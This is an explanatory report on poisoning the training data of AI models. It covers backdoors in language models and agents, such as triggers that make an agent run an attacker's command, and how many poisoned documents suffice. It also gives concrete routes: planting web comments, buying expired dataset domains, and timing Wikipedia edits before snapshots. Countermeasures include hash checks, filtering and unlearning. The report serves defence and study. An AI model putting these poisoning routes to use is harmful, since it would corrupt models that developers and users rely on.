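# Training Data Controls versus Repair of Poisoned AI Models

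## How training data is poisoned and what can be done about it

Data poisoning means deliberately placing material in an AI model's training data so that the model behaves as the attacker wants. The material may be text, images, or the labels that identify what an image shows. The attacker may never touch the finished model. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST, 2025) dates the first known attack to 2006, against software that learned to recognise computer worms. A decade later, spammers sent millions of emails to mislead Gmail's spam filter, and Twitter users corrupted Microsoft's chatbot Tay so badly in less than a day that the company withdrew it.

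Those systems kept learning from whatever strangers sent them. A large language model, the kind of program behind ChatGPT, learns mostly from text that its developer gathered beforehand. Someone could inspect that text before training, but there is far too much to read in full. A developer who worries about poison can keep suspect material out of the training set, or train first and later try to remove any damage that is discovered.

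### How a language model is made

Few companies publish how they build their models, but the Allen Institute for AI, a non-profit laboratory in Seattle, does. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) describes every stage of building one family of models. The first stage is a crawl, a bulk download of web pages. The Olmo team took 104 snapshots from Common Crawl, a free public archive of the web, containing 252.6 billion documents in total. The team then curated the data. Automatic filters removed spam, adult sites, pages of extreme length and pages without English text, which left 38.8 billion documents. Removing copies and near-copies left 9.7 billion. One person spending ten seconds on each, day and night, would need about 3,000 years to check them all. The team built the filters to remove junk, and they don't test whether a page's author meant harm.

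The final mixture contained 5.93 trillion tokens (a token is a word or a piece of one). Common Crawl supplied 76% of it, and most of the rest was academic papers, program code and mathematical web pages. In pretraining, the long first stage of training, the model predicts each next token in this mixture. The training software adjusts the model's weights, the billions of numbers that determine its output, to improve the predictions. For the larger Olmo 3 model, with 32 billion weights, pretraining and two short follow-up stages on selected text took about 47 days on up to 1,024 high-end chips. The result is a base model, which treats an instruction as text to complete rather than a command to carry out (*From Tokens To Agents*, 2026).

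Post-training turns the base model into an assistant. In supervised fine-tuning, the developer trains the model on example requests paired with good answers. Next, in preference training, people compare answers to the same request. The developer uses their choices either to adjust the language model directly or to train a separate reward model that predicts what people will prefer. In reinforcement learning, the model produces answers, a reward model or an automatic checker scores them, and training makes answers like the high-scoring ones more likely. All of Olmo 3's post-training took about nine days.

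### Where an outsider can add data

Anyone who can publish a web page can offer text to the next crawl. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025) considers this a particular worry for pretraining, and reports experiments in which as few as 250 documents were enough to poison a model. Propaganda already enters web crawls, whether or not it was written with AI in mind. DFRLab's *Pravda in the pipeline* (2026) reports an audit of Common Crawl that found pages from the Pravda network of pro-Russian sites, the Russian broadcaster RT, and Glassbridge, an operation close to the Chinese government. In some cases the auditors could get a major open-weight model, one whose weights anyone can download, to reproduce this content nearly word for word. This is good evidence that the text got past at least one developer's filters, but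 weaker evidence of how the model would answer an ordinary question on the same subject.

Attackers can also poison ready-made datasets. Some publishers distribute a list of web addresses instead of the pages themselves, and NIST notes that an attacker may be able to buy some of those domains and replace their content.

Fewer people contribute to post-training data, but many of them are also strangers to the developer. *Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models* (2026) describes organisations that collect example instructions from crowdworkers and open-source volunteers and find the results hard to vet. Preference data has the same weakness. An attacker who corrupts the comparisons corrupts the reward model, which then passes the fault to the language model during training (*Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models*, 2026). It is unclear how practical this is. Souly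 and colleagues mention infiltrated contractors as a possible route, but add that researchers have studied it less than poisoning through the web. In *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) assume that post-training data is usually private and safe. That assumption is probably more accurate for a large laboratory than for a small firm that fine-tunes on data it finds in a public repository.

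Small firms are also the most likely to start from a downloaded checkpoint, a saved copy of someone else's model weights. Kim, Lampos and Drayson (2026), in *Removing the NEEDLE in the Haystack*, note that people adapt and redistribute open-weight models without passing on the training data. Anyone who downloads one therefore inherits every earlier decision about its data without being able to review any of them. The publisher may have poisoned the model deliberately or may have unknowingly passed on someone else's poisoning.

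### What the attacker wants

The crudest aim of poisoning is to make a model worse at everything. NIST calls this availability poisoning, and researchers demonstrated it early on against spam filters, which began to block legitimate mail. Such broad damage usually shows up in the accuracy figures that developers already monitor.

A subtler attacker tries to give a model a lasting bias or false belief, so that it answers wrongly on one subject, whoever asks, and normally on everything else. Careless annotators could cause the same fault by accident. Goel, Prabhu and colleagues (2024), in *Corrective Machine Unlearning*, simulated it by swapping the labels on half the cats and half the dogs in a set of images. A score averaged over many subjects can hide such a fault, but anyone who tests the affected subject has a fair chance of noticing it. NIST classifies these attacks as targeted poisoning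 and calls them notoriously hard to defend against.

A backdoor is a hidden behaviour that appears only when the model's input contains a particular trigger, which may be a word, a phrase, a pattern in an image or a whole situation. In one harmless example, the model continues an English paragraph in English unless the paragraph ends with a certain phrase, which makes it continue in German. Souly and colleagues put this backdoor into Pythia, an open model with 6.9 billion weights, by resuming its pretraining from the half-way point on a mixture of clean and poisoned text. *Backdoor Unlearning Generalization* (Bouger, Lasnier and colleagues, 2026) also studied it, as one of eight backdoors across three families of models. It is a convenient test because software can tell German from English and the switch is already visible in a base model.

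A harmful backdoor has the same structure as a harmless one. In experiments by Hu and colleagues, the trigger made an agent (a model that operates a computer) run a command chosen by the attacker, and the backdoor survived post-training on clean data. The main experiment by Souly and colleagues used a cruder backdoor that makes the model write gibberish, but only after the trigger, so the model's accuracy scores stay normal.

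### Measuring a backdoor

Three percentages describe how well the German backdoor works. The attack success rate is the share of outputs that switch to German when the trigger is present. Clean accuracy is the share that stay in English when it is absent. Near-trigger accuracy is the share that stay in English when the prompt contains a phrase that only resembles the trigger, which shows how precisely the model has learned the real one. If a tester runs 1,000 prompts of each kind and gets German 970 times with the trigger, twice without it and 40 times with the similar phrase, the attack success rate is 97%, clean accuracy is 99.8% and near-trigger accuracy is 96%. An attacker wants all three to be high, while a defender wants to bring the attack success rate close to zero without changing clean accuracy.

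The attack success rate also depends on how many attempts the tester allows. Hu and colleagues ran each prompt 32 times and counted a success if any run produced the attacker's command. They reasoned that a deployed agent encounters a trigger over many turns and users. If the runs were independent, a backdoor that fired on 5% of runs would have a success rate of 1 − 0.95³², or about 81%, under this method. Success rates from different papers are comparable only when successes are counted the same way.

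A backdoor can also seem to work by chance. A model with no backdoor rarely switches into German, but it often writes gloomy text, so some of its outputs will look like successes for a backdoor that makes text gloomy. Running the triggered prompts through a clean model shows how often this happens. When Hu and colleagues did this, the clean models never produced the command.

Ordinary benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions with agreed answers, miss backdoors because the questions don't contain the trigger. A benchmark score is in effect a form of clean accuracy, which a careful attacker leaves unchanged. In the largest models that Hu and colleagues trained, with 4 billion weights, the average benchmark score after pretraining was 58.5% for the poisoned versions and 58.3% for the clean one. After post-training, the poisoned models got the first token of a computer command right somewhat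 more often than the clean model (67.2% against 64.6%) and the whole command slightly less often (11.5% against 11.9%). These differences would not make a tester suspicious. Adding more questions helps little, because if the trigger is three particular words in a particular order, drawn from a vocabulary of 50,000, there are 125 trillion phrases to try.

### Prevention and repair

Developers take preventive measures before they know which data is bad, or whether any of it is. They need access to the data and some assumption about how poison would differ from the rest. One measure is to check a downloaded file against its published cryptographic hash, a short fingerprint that changes if any part of the file changes. This works only if the attacker altered the file after its publisher computed the hash. Preferring trusted sources works only if provenance, the record of where data came from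 and who handled it, is a fair guide to honesty. Filtering works only if poisoned text looks unusual. NIST reports that filtering works better when the attacker controls a relatively large fraction of the data, and warns that finding poison in a very large corpus may be very difficult. When a preventive measure works, it can stop a bias as well as a backdoor, and nobody has to discover the trigger.

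Some defences work during training. Li, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Evolving Safety Landscape of Multi-Modal Large Language Models*, describe methods that pick out reliable examples or limit the effect of poisoned ones. These methods require control of the training run, so someone who downloads a finished model cannot use them.

The options for repairing a model that may be poisoned depend on what the developer knows. If an audit or a tip-off has identified poisoned examples, the developer can train again from the start without them (exact retraining) or use unlearning, which changes the existing model so that it behaves as if it had never been trained on them. Both approaches depend heavily on finding all the poisoned examples. Goel and colleagues write S_m for the set of all manipulated examples and S_f for the ones the developer has found, so that α = |S_f| / |S_m| is the share found.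 At α = 1, exact retraining gives the best result available. When α is lower, the new training data still contains poison, and the model can learn the fault again. In their tests on image classifiers with 1% of the training images manipulated, retraining did not remove the effect even when 80% of the manipulated images had been found.

Sometimes the defender knows the trigger instead, perhaps because a scan of the model recovered it. For the German backdoor, the developer could then train the model on texts that contain the trigger phrase and continue in English. Kim and colleagues avoid further training by comparing the model's internal activity on prompts with and without the trigger, then editing the weights to suppress the difference. Their method does not need the original training data, so it is an option for downloaded checkpoints. A defender who has the poisoned examples can often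 identify the trigger from them, but finding the examples from the trigger requires a training set to search.

Repair is hardest when the defender knows neither. Clean training (further training on data believed to contain no poison) and some forms of pruning (removing selected parts of the network) do not require the trigger. However, Kim and colleagues find that the success of published methods that work without the trigger varies across models and attacks, and Bouger and colleagues find that removal methods typically need the trigger, a clean reference model or a lot of computing. Without the trigger, a defender also cannot measure the attack success rate, and so cannot directly check whether a repair worked. Souly and colleagues saw their German backdoor weaken slowly under continued training on clean text, so the evidence does not fully support DFRLab's claim that a full retrain is the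 only fix once harmful content is in the weights.

### Cost, coverage and tested performance

A developer choosing among these measures has to weigh each one's expense and side effects, which attacks it can counter, and how it has performed in trials. The measures take computing and staff time, filters also discard good data, and repairs can reduce a model's abilities. Exact retraining is the most expensive option. Ettinger and colleagues estimate that training their 32-billion-weight model took about 56 days and cost $2.75 million at $2 per chip-hour.

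A defense can work well against some attacks and still miss others. A hash check may take little compute and reliably detect changes to a page, but it will miss poison that was there before the publisher recorded the hash. A repair that cancels a trigger won't remove a bias that the attacker planted without one.

A filter's tested performance is its recall (the share of poisoned items it catches) and its false-positive rate (the share of clean items it wrongly removes). A repair's is the attack success rate before and after, read together with clean accuracy. Not every good result carries over to language models. NIST cautions that researchers designed most backdoor defences for image classifiers and fixed trigger patterns. The language models in pretraining experiments are also small by commercial standards, with at most 13 billion weights in Souly and colleagues' work and 4 billion in Hu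 and colleagues' work. Hu and colleagues found that the attack success rate rose with model size, so a defence that works on a small model may do worse on a larger one.

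## Estimating how much poison could reach a training set

How much a developer should spend on defences depends on how exposed the training set is. Estimating that exposure requires knowing how many poisoned documents it takes to change the model and how many an outsider could get past the crawler and the filters. Researchers have published an estimate of each, but for different kinds of poison, so the two are harder to combine than they first appear.

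### How many documents are enough

Earlier research usually described an attack by its poison share, the fraction of the training set that the attacker controls. If an attack needs a fixed share, models become safer as their training sets grow, because the attacker has to supply more text. For Olmo 3, 0.1% of the pretraining mixture would be almost 6 billion tokens, the length of some 50,000 novels. In October 2025, Souly and colleagues tested whether an attack's success depends instead on the poison count, the number of poisoned documents.

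The researchers trained models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion weights from scratch. Each model had about 20 tokens of text per weight, which earlier research had found to be the best use of a given amount of computing. To separate the effects of model size and data quantity, they also trained the two smaller sizes on half and double that amount of text. The training sets therefore ranged from 6 billion to 260 billion tokens. The researchers scattered 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents at random through each training set and ran each of the 24 combinations three times, producing 72 models.

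The team tested the simple gibberish backdoor by comparing the model's output with and without the trigger on 300 prompts. They measured perplexity, which is how hard a text is to predict and is very high for gibberish, and counted a rise of more than 50 as a success. With 250 poisoned documents the rise exceeded 200 at every model size, and with 100 the attack failed at every size, so the threshold for this backdoor lies between the two. The 250 documents averaged 1,680 tokens each, or 420,000 tokens in all. That was 0.0035% of the standard training set for the smallest model and 0.00016% for the largest, which was trained on more than 20 times as much clean text.

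The German backdoor followed the same rule. Souly and colleagues varied the poison share from 0.1% to 5%, and the attack success rate depended on how many poisoned examples the model had seen. When they packed many poisoned examples into the same batch (the group of examples a model processes before each update to its weights), the attack needed more of them to succeed. Someone who posts text on the web can't control batches, so this matters little for estimating exposure.

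Fine-tuning gave similar results. Souly and colleagues used OpenAI's public fine-tuning service to put the German backdoor into GPT-3.5 Turbo, with 1,000, 10,000 or 100,000 examples in total. In all three cases the attack success rate passed 80% with between 50 and 90 poisoned examples. The team fitted a formula to these runs, in which n is the total number of examples and β the number of poisoned ones:

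attack success rate = (2/n)^(0.9^β)

Fixing the success rate at some value s and solving for β gives

β = [ln ln(n/2) − ln ln(1/s)] / ln(1/0.9)

The total n appears only inside a double logarithm, so β grows extremely slowly as n increases. Raising n from 1,000 examples to 100,000 increases β by ln(10.8/6.2)/0.105, or about five. Adding clean data is therefore a very poor way to dilute this kind of poison. Souly and colleagues caution that other formulas could fit the same range of data, so this one may not hold for much larger sets.

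The number 250 is much less general than the rule that success depends on the count of poisoned examples rather than their share of the data. In the GPT-3.5 Turbo experiments, changing the learning rate (the size of each weight adjustment) moved the requirement from 20 poisoned examples to 90. The requirement also depends on the behaviour being implanted. *SilentCall* (2026) covers 161 fine-tuning runs that tried to implant a hidden tool call in an agent with 4 billion weights. Success again depended on the count, but no run with fewer than 750 poisoned examples installed the backdoor, even when those examples made up almost half the data. Success became common at about 1,000. The rule itself may not hold everywhere, since the strength of at least one other attack, described in the section on filtering, depended on the poisoned share.

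Hu and colleagues tried 250 documents in pretraining with a much harder backdoor, which makes an agent run an attacker's command. The finished agents never ran it, at any of the three model sizes. With 2,500 documents, the largest model ran it on 1.4% of prompts, allowing 32 attempts at each. With 50,000 documents, the rate was 0.8% for that model and 20.8% for a smaller one. This irregular pattern may be noise, because each figure comes from a single training run. Hu and colleagues also measured success after post-training, while Souly and colleagues measured the gibberish backdoor straight after pretraining, so the gap may come partly from what post-training removed and partly from the harder task. For now, 250 is best treated as the number of documents needed for a very easy backdoor.

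### From a web comment to the training set

The other half of the estimate concerns access. Expired domains and Wikipedia snapshots give an attacker a way into particular sources, but most pretraining text comes from millions of unrelated sites. Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, looked at a feature that many of those sites share, the public comment section. Their method, HalfLife, estimates the probability that a piece of text planted on a web page ends up in a finished training set. It multiplies three probabilities:

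P(included) = P(page accepts the text) × P(text is captured) × P(page survives filtering)

The second and third probabilities each apply only to pages that have passed the step before.

Graf and colleagues first scanned 181,857 pages from a late-2025 Common Crawl snapshot and found comment systems on 3.4% of them. Next, they downloaded copies of the pages and replaced real comments with short questions and answers averaging 37.5 words. They ran these copies through the program that Olmo 3's developers use to extract plain text from web pages, which kept 71.9% of the planted comments. Finally, they applied the same project's filters. Simple rules about length, repetition and symbols passed 28.8% of the pages, English-language checks passed 40.4% of the remainder, and an automatic quality score passed 47.1% of what was left. Together, the filters let through 5.5% of the pages. Removing duplicate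 documents made no difference.

The product is 0.034 × 0.719 × 0.055, or about 0.13%. To get 250 poisoned pages into the training set, an attacker choosing pages at random would have to try about 192,000 pages (250 / 0.0013).

| Stage | Share that passes | Pages left |
|---|---|---|
| Pages tried | | 192,000 |
| Page has a comment section | 3.4% | 6,500 |
| Comment appears in the extracted text | 71.9% | 4,700 |
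| Page passes the simple rules | 28.8% | 1,350 |
| Page passes the English checks | 40.4% | 550 |
| Page passes the quality score | 47.1% | 260 |

(The last figure is slightly above 250 because of rounding.)

The 192,000 figure overstates the work, because an attacker could skip the 97% of pages that have no comment section and try to post on only about 6,500. But many comment sections require an account. Graf and colleagues found that in a larger set of 372,883 pages with comments, 84,429 (23%) accept posts without one. An attacker limited to those would have to look through roughly 850,000 pages to find 6,500 that were open. Spam campaigns already work at this scale, so the amount of work doesn't rule the attack out.

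Filters of this kind judge the whole page, so whether a short comment survives seems to depend mostly on the rest of the page. Pages survived filtering 7.2% of the time with their original comments and 5.5% of the time with planted ones, a difference that Graf and colleagues do not consider significant. They also had a language model revise the planted comments over several rounds, using the filter results as feedback, but survival did not improve significantly. A quality filter therefore removes a lot of planted text by accident, but it gives a developer no particular protection against text planted on a good page.

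Graf and colleagues point out that 0.13% is about twice Wikipedia's share of the documents in Olmo 3's data collection, which is 0.067%. This comparison overstates the attacker's reach because it assumes the attacker comments on every page that accepts comments, and it compares a share of crawled pages with a share of the documents that survived filtering.

HalfLife also practically rules out advertising networks as a route, even though they let a buyer place content on thousands of sites without each owner's approval. Graf and colleagues examined more than a million advertising slots on 330,567 archived pages and found no text advertisements. About 93% of the slots were empty placeholders, because the advertisement loads only when a browser runs the page's code, and Common Crawl saves the page without running it. They then revisited 10,000 pages with a crawler that does run the code. Most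 advertisements now loaded, but inside sealed frames whose contents never become part of the page's text. The few slots that did contain text held Google's automatic topic suggestions or stray program code. The middle factor in the equation is therefore practically zero for these advertisements. Graf and colleagues did not study sponsored articles, which a site's owner publishes as ordinary text.

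A developer can do the same calculation with its own crawler and filters to see where a change would help most. For example, stripping comments out of pages would bring the middle factor close to zero for this route as well, but it would also remove any useful text in the comments.

### Whether the two estimates can be combined

Graf and colleagues take the 250-document threshold from Souly and colleagues and conclude that an attacker could reach it through comments. The arithmetic is right, but nobody has shown that 250 comments would have the same effect as 250 of Souly's documents.

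Length is the most obvious difference. A comment of 37.5 words is about 50 tokens, so 250 comments contain about 12,500 tokens, compared with 420,000 in the original experiment. If the amount of poisoned text matters, and not just the number of documents, an attacker would need about 8,400 comments to match the experiment. At the same inclusion rate, the attacker would have to try about 6.5 million pages, of which 220,000 have comments. Experiments have not settled which quantity matters, so the estimate of the attacker's work is uncertain by a factor of more than 30.

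The content also differs, since Souly and colleagues planted gibberish and the planted comments were fluent prose. Some developers now have a language model rewrite web pages in cleaner English before training on them. Graf and colleagues tested how this affects poison and found that garbled text survived rewriting in 1.2% of documents, while claims that one company is better than another survived in 65.3%. A pipeline that includes rewriting would therefore remove most of the gibberish, for which the 250-document threshold was established, but keep most of the comparative claims, for which no threshold is known.

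Graf and colleagues tested whether such claims affect a model. They trained models with 65 million to 1.3 billion weights on web text mixed with statements favouring one of two rivals, such as Boeing over Airbus. They measured how often the model assigned a higher probability to a new statement favouring the attacker's choice than to the same statement with the names swapped. With poison at 0.001% of tokens, this rate rose from 52.5% to 63.7% for the largest model. Much of the shift disappeared in post-training.

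This experiment fixed the poison's share of the training set, so the amount of poison grew with the size of the set. For the largest model, 0.001% of the training set is about 520,000 tokens, equivalent to more than 10,000 comments. The smallest model's run came closest to 250 comments, with the equivalent of roughly 520, and there the figure rose by only three points. The test also measures which of two ready-made statements the model assigns a higher probability, which is only indirect evidence of what it would tell a user who asked about aircraft.

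The inclusion estimate relies on one set of filters, the published ones behind Olmo 3, and a company with private filters could get a very different result. It is also a simulation, because Graf and colleagues posted nothing on real sites for ethical reasons, so the 3.4% doesn't account for spam blockers or moderators who delete comments. They did check that comments appeared in the text extracted from their own test copies of WordPress, the most common comment platform in their sample, but they had set those copies to allow anonymous posting. Spam blockers, moderation and limits on anonymous posting all make 0.13% look too high for a typical site. However, an attacker who selected pages carefully might do better than the average, and a comment that stays online could get into more than one crawl.

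The exposure is still not negligible. The 6,500 pages in the example are a tiny part of the web, and a well-funded group could manage even 220,000. Developers cannot yet say what such a group would achieve.

### Attempts on the real web

Activists are already trying to poison training data. In January 2026 a group launched Poison Fountain, which supplies faulty code for website owners to hide in their pages, where crawlers will collect it. Landymore (2026) reports in *Engineers Deploy “Poison Fountain” That Scrambles Brains of AI Systems* that the group wants to damage AI systems because it considers them a threat to humanity. At the time nobody knew how many sites would take part, or whether AI companies could easily remove the code.

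Other activists write false stories and wait for AI systems to repeat them. A Reddit group devoted to this began in January 2026 and had 46,000 followers by August, according to AdNews' *Poison groups are ‘lobotomising’ AI systems* (2026). One of the group's favourite false stories is that US Vice President JD Vance died of rabies. In June, AI answers on the search engine DuckDuckGo included the false claim that Vance had given rabies to President Trump and that both had died of it. Dellinger (2026), in *DuckDuckGo, Unable to Resist the Pull of AI*, attributes the mistake partly to the activists and partly to software that combined several sources badly.

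The activists succeeded, but probably not by poisoning training data. An AI search tool looks up web pages when a user asks a question and adds them to the model's input. A false page can therefore change the answer on the day it appears, without changing the model's weights. DuckDuckGo uses models that Anthropic, OpenAI and Mistral have already trained. If the story came from its search results, removing the pages would fix the problem, and the model would not need repair.

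The same distinction is important for the best-known state-linked attempt. The Pravda network of pro-Russian sites published more than 3.6 million articles in 2024, according to *TildeOpen LLM* (2026), which cites the figure in explaining why the model's developers excluded the network's domains. Few people seem to read the articles. The Decoder found that one of the sites had fewer than 1,000 visitors a day. Axios' *Russian disinformation floods AI chatbots, study finds* (2025) reported that NewsGuard, a company that tracks misinformation, concluded that the network aims to influence chatbots rather than people.

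NewsGuard tested ten chatbots on 15 false stories that the network had spread. The chatbots repeated the stories 33% of the time, according to Daly, a reporter for the Ukrainian outlet United24 Media. These were finished products, and several, such as Perplexity and Microsoft's Copilot, search the web before answering, so the test can't show that training data was poisoned. Some news reports still treated the result as proof, among them Meduza's *Russian disinformation network flooded training data to manipulate Western AI chatbots* (2025). DFRLab describes the earlier investigations of the network, including NewsGuard's, as evidence about what chatbots retrieve. DFRLab's own audit found near-verbatim copying, which is better evidence of an effect on training.

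Ordinary state media enter training sets in far greater numbers. In *The World as Viewed by 136 Countries*, Li, Haider and colleagues (2026) searched FineWeb, a public collection of filtered web text that many developers use for pretraining. Its English portion contains 8.26 million pages from Russian state outlets, counting pages again when they recur in later crawls. State media from all countries made up 0.19% of the English pages in 2025, but the share is much higher in languages with little text online, reaching 17.8% in Uyghur. Most of these outlets write for human readers, so their articles are not poison in the strict sense, but their presence in FineWeb shows that a government can get far more than 250 documents past general-purpose filters.

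The clearest evidence that such text changes a model comes from Waight, Yang and colleagues' *State Media Control Influences Large Language Models* (2026). They found that 1.64% of the Chinese documents in CulturaX, another public training set, matched material scripted or curated by the Chinese state. They then continued pretraining Llama 2, an open model with 13 billion weights, on such articles. After as few as 6,400 documents, the model's answers to political questions in Chinese were more favourable to the government than the original model's almost 80% of the time. The model used no search tool, so the change must have come from training. However, they trained it on a concentrated set of these articles after its normal pretraining, whereas in a real crawl the articles would be scattered among billions of other pages.

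The evidence for commercial models is less direct. Waight and colleagues gave such models the first half of distinctive phrases from Chinese state media, and the models completed them correctly 3% to 10% of the time, which suggests that the phrases were in their training data. The models also gave more favourable answers about China's leaders in Chinese than in English. This is consistent with an effect of state media, but other differences between Chinese and English text could contribute.

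None of these investigations found a backdoor that an outsider had planted in a commercial model through the web, but they were not designed to look for one.

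## Checking that the data downloaded is the data that was reviewed

*Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical* (Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues, 2023) described two attacks that rely much less on luck than planting comments on web pages, which works only if a crawler collects the comments and a filter keeps them. In split-view poisoning, the attacker changes a file after a dataset's publisher has collected and reviewed it, but before a developer downloads it. In frontrunning, the attacker edits a site such as Wikipedia just before a scheduled copy, so the edit stays in the copy even if editors remove it from the site minutes later.

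### Datasets that are lists of links

Many large image datasets are tables of web addresses and captions, and each user downloads the images from the original sites. Storage costs, privacy and copyright are all reasons to distribute datasets this way. LAION-5B has more than five billion entries, and its images would take up several hundred terabytes. *A Common Pool of Privacy Problems* (2025) describes the same arrangement for CommonPool, which has 12.8 billion captioned images, and notes that every user has to scrape the web again.

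Someone who downloads the images in a dataset years after its table of web addresses and captions was published gets whatever those addresses serve that day. Website owners rent their domain names, and when an owner stops paying, anyone can take over the name and serve new files at the old addresses. The new owner doesn't need to know when developers will download the dataset, because every later download will include the new files. The new owner can't change the captions, since they are in the publisher's table. Text collections are less exposed to this attack. Common Crawl, for instance, distributes its own stored copies of pages, which don't change when a website does.

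In May and August 2022, Carlini and colleagues looked up every domain in ten datasets, each time from two data centres, and counted a domain as expired only if all four lookups failed. Expired domains held 0.29% of the images in the largest part of LAION-5B, which came out in 2022, and 6.48% of those in PubFig, a set of celebrity faces from 2010. At the domain prices the researchers found, an attacker could have controlled at least 0.01% of any of the ten datasets for $1,000. Controlling 0.01% of LAION-400M (about 41,000 images) or COYO-700M (about 75,000) would have cost no more than $60 a year. COYO-700M had taken nearly a year to collect, and on the day of its release 0.1% of its images were already on expired domains that cost less than $1,000 in total.

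To test whether so few images matter, the team trained a version of CLIP, a model that matches images with captions, on an altered copy of LAION-400M. For each target, they replaced 1,000 images, or 0.00025% of the dataset, all from domains they could have bought for $1,000. The model mislabelled the target picture in six cases out of ten. In a second test, a safety filter that relies on CLIP wrongly flagged nine out of ten harmless pictures. The attacker needs images whose existing captions suit the purpose, so $1,000 is a better guide to the cost of a working attack than $60.

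The attack also works only if people still download the old lists. The researchers bought six expired domains from each dataset, logged the image requests, and answered each with a "not found" error. They counted a download only when a single internet address requested at least 90% of a dataset's images on their domains, and at least half of that address's requests to those domains were for that dataset. Even by this strict count, an attacker could have poisoned more than 800 downloads in six months. CC3M, a set of 3.3 million captioned images from 2018, still had at least 29 downloads a month.

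Carlini and colleagues found no sign that anyone had carried out the attack. They searched for domains that had changed hands and begun to serve different images. Among the CC3M domains with more than ten images, they found one, whose new owner was serving advertisements. In LAION-400M, over four million domains had at least one changed image, so the team inspected a few thousand, including the 700 with the most changes, and found none that looked malicious. The search makes a large attack before August 2022 unlikely, but it could easily have missed a small one.

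### Comparing hashes

A publisher can prevent split-view poisoning by adding a hash of each image to its row in the table. The publisher computes the hash when it collects the image, using a cryptographic hash function such as SHA-256. A user who later downloads a file from the same address computes its hash and discards the file unless the two hashes match. Nobody knows how to make a different file with the same SHA-256 hash, so the check catches practically every replaced image.

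The hashes take little storage. Each is 32 bytes, so the hashes for all of LAION-5B would take about 190 gigabytes. The images filled 240 terabytes even after resizing, according to the PyPI page for *img2dataset*, a program for downloading such datasets.

The main drawback of checking hashes is that it discards harmless images, because websites often resize, crop or re-encode their pictures, and any of these changes the hash. Carlini and colleagues had the original CC3M files from 2018 and downloaded the images from the same addresses again in 2023.

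| CC3M images | Number | Share of original |
|---|---|---|
| In the 2018 dataset | 3.3 million | 100% |
| Still online in 2023 | 2.9 million | 88% |
| Still online with the same hash | 1.1 million | 33% |

The check would therefore discard 1.8 million of the 2.9 million available images, or 62%. Almost all of those would be false positives, since the search for abuse had found no attack on this dataset. A few would still be worth discarding, because the original picture has been replaced by an advertisement or placeholder that doesn't match the caption.

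A developer who downloads a list soon after its release should lose less data, but the evidence doesn't show how much less. In LAION-400M, 175 million images differed measurably from the originals after five months, and 183 million after nine. The team had kept only numerical summaries of the original images, so some of the early differences may come from how the team processed the two copies of each image.

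Checking a perceptual hash, which stays the same when an image changes only slightly, would keep more of the harmless images. But researchers have shown that an attacker can alter a different image until its perceptual hash matches, so the check offers little protection against deliberate poisoning.

Reviewers accepted the paper for a 2024 security conference but complained that the attack works only where standard integrity checks are absent. Carlini and colleagues replied that every large dataset of the previous decade lacked these checks. They added that LAION-400M's maintainers had made hashes optional because "many people prefer a high accuracy model to a secure one". The reviewers were right that integrity checks were already a well-known solution, but the CC3M figures show why developers might choose not to use them.

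Discarding a changed image only if its domain also appears to have changed hands would keep more of the data. Carlini and colleagues used this test only to look for past attacks and did not evaluate it as a defence. In CC3M it flagged just three of the domains with more than ten images, and two of those were false alarms caused by a lapse in registration. The test would miss an attacker who broke into a website or had owned it all along, and looking up the registration of millions of domains would take time.

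### Edits timed for a Wikipedia snapshot

Wikipedia doesn't allow crawlers to copy its live site in bulk. It publishes snapshots instead, and many training sets include text from them. In 2022, Wikipedia began copying the English edition on the 1st and 20th of each month. This took nearly a day and went through the articles in a fixed order, so an outsider could use earlier snapshots to estimate when a particular article would be copied. Carlini and colleagues' predictions were mostly within 30 minutes of their best estimate of the true time, which was uncertain by about as much.

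"Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets Is Practical" estimates that an attacker could have got a malicious edit into 6.5% of the English Wikipedia articles in a snapshot. The estimate combines the uncertainty in predicting when an article will be copied with the speed at which editors reverted edits between January 2021 and June 2022. About 32% of reverts took more than an hour. Of the 35 other languages examined, 22 were more vulnerable than English, and the estimates ranged from 0.95% to 25.3%. Smaller editions tend to be more exposed because copying them takes less time and is easier to predict.

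Wikipedia limits how fast people can edit and bans vandals, which would stop anyone from attacking every article, so the 6.5% is not a forecast. The estimate is otherwise cautious, because it assumes one attempt per article and the worst timing for the attacker. It also uses only edits that someone eventually reverted, and a subtle edit that nobody notices would be more likely to succeed. Carlini and colleagues made no edits themselves.

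An attacker would need far less than 6.5% of Wikipedia, since 250 documents were enough for Souly and colleagues' gibberish backdoor. If each edit had a 6.5% chance of being in the snapshot, an attacker would have to make about 3,850 edits (250 / 0.065) to get 250 into it. But thousands of bad edits in one day would be conspicuous, and each would have to be long to match the documents in that experiment.

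One of the two ways Carlini and colleagues propose to protect snapshots is to copy the articles in random order over a longer period. If copying takes T hours and editors remove a bad edit after Δ hours, a randomly chosen article has only a Δ/T chance of being copied while the edit is up. With their average Δ of 2.5 hours and a T of 24 hours, that chance is about 10%. This can't be compared directly with the 6.5% estimated for the existing system, because the 6.5% comes from a cautious calculation for each article, while the 10% comes from a simple average that a few very slow reverts push up. An attacker who keeps restoring the edit would have a better than 10% chance of success.

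The other defence is to hold the copy for a day and apply any reverts made in that time before releasing it. In the revert data, editors undid 50% of the edits within five minutes and 90% within a day, so a one-day wait would cut the surviving vandalism from 50% to 10%. Only changes by trusted editors should be applied, since an attacker could otherwise use the delay to delete good text. A day's delay matters little for a training set that a developer will use for months. Neither defence helps with an edit that no editor recognises as malicious, or with articles and languages that few people watch.

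A developer could also apply this idea without Wikimedia's help. Wikipedia's edit history is public, so the developer could wait a few days after a snapshot and leave out any version of an article that editors had since reverted.

### What a matching hash proves

A matching hash proves that the data hasn't changed since the hash was computed, but the data may already have been poisoned by then. If an attacker gets an edit into a Wikipedia snapshot before its release, every user who checks the snapshot's hash will find a match. Hash checks also miss planted comments and the Pravda articles that DFRLab found in Common Crawl.

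A more serious example is LAION-5B, in which the Stanford Internet Observatory found 1,673 references to images of child abuse in late 2023, according to heise online's *RE-LAION-5B*. A hash check would have accepted any of these images that had not changed since LAION collected them. LAION (2024) later used lists of links and image hashes from child-protection organisations to find the entries it had to remove. A hash can identify a known bad file as reliably as a known good one, but only after someone has found the bad file.

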